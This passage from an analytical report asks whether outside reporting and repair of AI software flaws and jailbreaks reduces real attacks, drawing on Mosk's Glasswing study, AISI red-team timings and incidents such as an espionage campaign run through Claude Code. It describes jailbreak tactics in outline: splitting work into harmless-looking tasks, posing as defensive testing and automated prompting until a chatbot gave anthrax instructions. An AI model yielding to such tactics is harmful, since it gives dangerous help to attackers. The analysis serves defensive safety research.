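Mosk's study comes closest to a test of whether finding more flaws reduces attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first partners in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than any public one at finding software flaws. Chinese firms could never get access, because Anthropic's terms already excluded them. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms before and after the launch. He also compared the members with 26 large firms from other countries, but only until the programme expanded in June.

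After the launch, the Glasswing members more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to the Chinese firms. In the six months before the launch, attackers had used 1.4% of the members' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

Of the flaws that the members published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. Mosk therefore goes further than the detailed results by writing in the abstract that the model helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. If a company publishes 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers still use two, the share exploited falls from 2% to 1%, but its customers suffer the same number of attacks.

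Public exploit code increased roughly in line with the number of flaws, but attacks didn't, which counts against the fear that publishing more flaws would lead to more attacks. This may be because attackers can use only so many flaws at once and choose the most profitable. Mosk's data rules out a doubling of attacks, but not a smaller rise or fall.

It may also be too early to see a benefit. Before the launch, attackers had probably prepared most of the exploits they used between April and September 2026. The members have only about four zero-days a month between them, so even a large drop would be hard to detect. Finding flaws also can't help until somebody fixes them. Anthropic said that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still unpublished, whereas Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra publications a month.

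The programme also changed where independent researchers looked. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese vendors. Some of the drop may continue an earlier trend. If attackers move in the same way, a company that fixes flaws in its own code may lead them to target other companies' code instead.

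### Fifty interchangeable jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are substitutes for one another, because someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot can use any that works. By contrast, an attacker who wants to break into a particular server may need one of a few flaws in its software.

If a model has 50 universal jailbreaks and attackers find each one independently at the earlier rate of 0.02 a month, the combined rate is 50 × 0.02 = 1 a month. The expected wait for the first is one divided by that rate, or one month.

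| What the company does | Jailbreaks left | Expected wait for the first discovery | Chance of a discovery within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1.00 month | 63% |
| Fixes one | 49 | 1.02 months | 62% |
| Blocks 45 | 5 | 10 months | 10% |

Fixing a model's only jailbreak would shut attackers out completely, but when there are 50, fixing one delays them by about 15 hours. A company that fixes jailbreaks one at a time can therefore handle every report perfectly and still prevent almost no exploitation, which is why repairs that block a whole class of jailbreaks matter so much. Even after the company has blocked 45, attackers have a 45% chance of finding one of the remaining five within six months.

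Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of jailbreaks for some models, so fifty is not an excessive number. But many of those jailbreaks share a few techniques, so one repair might remove dozens, and a company needs fewer repairs than there are jailbreaks.

The example also assumes that every jailbreak is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that attackers find ten easy ones at a rate of 0.09 a month each and 40 hard ones at 0.0025 a month each. The total rate is still 1 a month, but fixing the ten easy jailbreaks cuts it to 0.1, the same reduction as fixing 45 of the equally hard ones. Outside researchers, like attackers, tend to find the easy ones first, so their reports help more than the table suggests.

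Substitutes can also come from another company. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, or from an open-weight model with its refusal training removed, even the best possible repair delays him only as long as it takes to switch. A repair prevents more when the repaired model can do something that no easily jailbroken model can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that in that case, strong safeguards can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Others can use the delay to prepare, for instance by patching the software that criminals would attack.

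The repair for a prompt injection flaw determines how many alternative attacks remain. If developers block one planted sentence, attackers can still reword it in countless ways, but a confirmation step before an agent sends email applies however the sentence is worded.

### How long AISI takes to find a jailbreak

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it judges safeguards by how long its experts need to find one.

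Its best-known comparison involves two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse. On the later one, the same result took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives more of these times:

| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
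| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The ten-minute attack used a jailbreak that was already public, but the expert had to invent a new one for the later system. Successful repair should look roughly like this, because an attacker can no longer copy a method from the internet and needs the skill to devise one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

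The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from outside reports. AISI credits several changes that companies made at about the same time, including new training methods, extra monitoring, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. The models' growing intelligence probably explains little of it. In a public contest, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

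Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the skill of one team, which improves with practice, so a stronger safeguard could look no better than an old one. Seven hours also overstates the protection, because only one person has to spend that long. If that person publishes the jailbreak, everybody else can use it within a few minutes, until the company notices.

The time needed to jailbreak a model hasn't risen steadily. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express, reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is far longer than the ten minutes reported in the 2025 talk for subjects outside biology, but the model and the requests were different. In another test, the team sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making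 anthrax. As more attackers automate the search, hours of expert work will become a less useful measure of how hard a jailbreak is for them.

### Attackers who have used AI flaws

Attackers have exploited ordinary code flaws in AI software after researchers reported them. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw (CVE-2025-3248) in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The developers had already released a fix, so, as with sudo, the victims were people who hadn't installed it.

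Ray is a program that spreads AI work across many computers. *ShadowRay* (Oligo Security, 2024) reported that attackers had spent about seven months taking over Ray servers that required no password. Researchers had told Ray's maker about the problem, but the company disputed that it was a flaw, because it intended Ray to run only on protected networks. Reporting a weakness doesn't prevent exploitation if the vendor rejects the report and customers keep using the product unsafely.

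There is less evidence on jailbreaks, and it is often second-hand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports on Boko Haram that mention troubleshooting weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. They also say that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks for hacking. They don't identify the jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether anyone had reported them to a company beforehand.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a fuller account of one case. It reports that a group Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers used two known tricks, dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and pretending to be doing defensive security testing. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with a related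 pretence, so the general weakness remained despite whatever Anthropic had done about the first case.

Attackers who use AI don't necessarily exploit a flaw in it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" that shut down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, but doesn't mention a jailbreak. The attackers could have used an open-weight model without safeguards, or asked for help that no safeguard was meant to refuse. Better jailbreak reporting would not have helped in either case.

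In other cases, a repair seems to have come in time. Microsoft took four months to fix EchoLeak and had no evidence that anybody had used it against its customers during that period. By Householder and Spring's measure, this was a success, but it is unclear whether any attacker would have found the flaw in those four months.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare how often attackers succeed against similar AI systems with and without outside reporting and repair. Companies publish the number of flaws they have fixed or the share of test attacks they block, and AISI publishes the time its experts need to break a system's safeguards. None of these figures measures how many real attacks were prevented.

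AI companies could use their own logs to estimate, at least partly, how much exploitation a repair prevents. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff could search for earlier uses of it, which would show how often attackers use a jailbreak before it is reported. After the repair, they could track the accounts that had been using it. The repair prevented some exploitation if most of those users gave up, but very little if most got the same help by another method within a week. Privacy rules and deleted records would limit the search, and users who moved to another company's model would look as if they had given up.

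Comparing companies would help with that problem. When some developers learn of a transferable jailbreak before others, researchers could compare its use on both groups' models during the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's members share jailbreaks with one another but not yet with outsiders, which creates such gaps without anyone deliberately leaving a dangerous flaw open. Slow triage also creates them, since similar reports wait for different lengths of time. The two groups would differ in other ways too, as Mosk's American and Chinese firms did, so researchers would need to know how often attackers succeeded on each model before the first report.

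To do any of this, researchers need four dates for each flaw: when someone reported it, when the company fixed it, when an attacker first used it and when it became public. Even with these dates, the most serious harms are too rare to count. If nobody makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help in the next five years, that could equally be because repairs were excellent or because few people were able and willing to try. For those harms, researchers would have to count how often people with apparently dangerous aims got detailed answers, and judge separately how much those answers would have helped.
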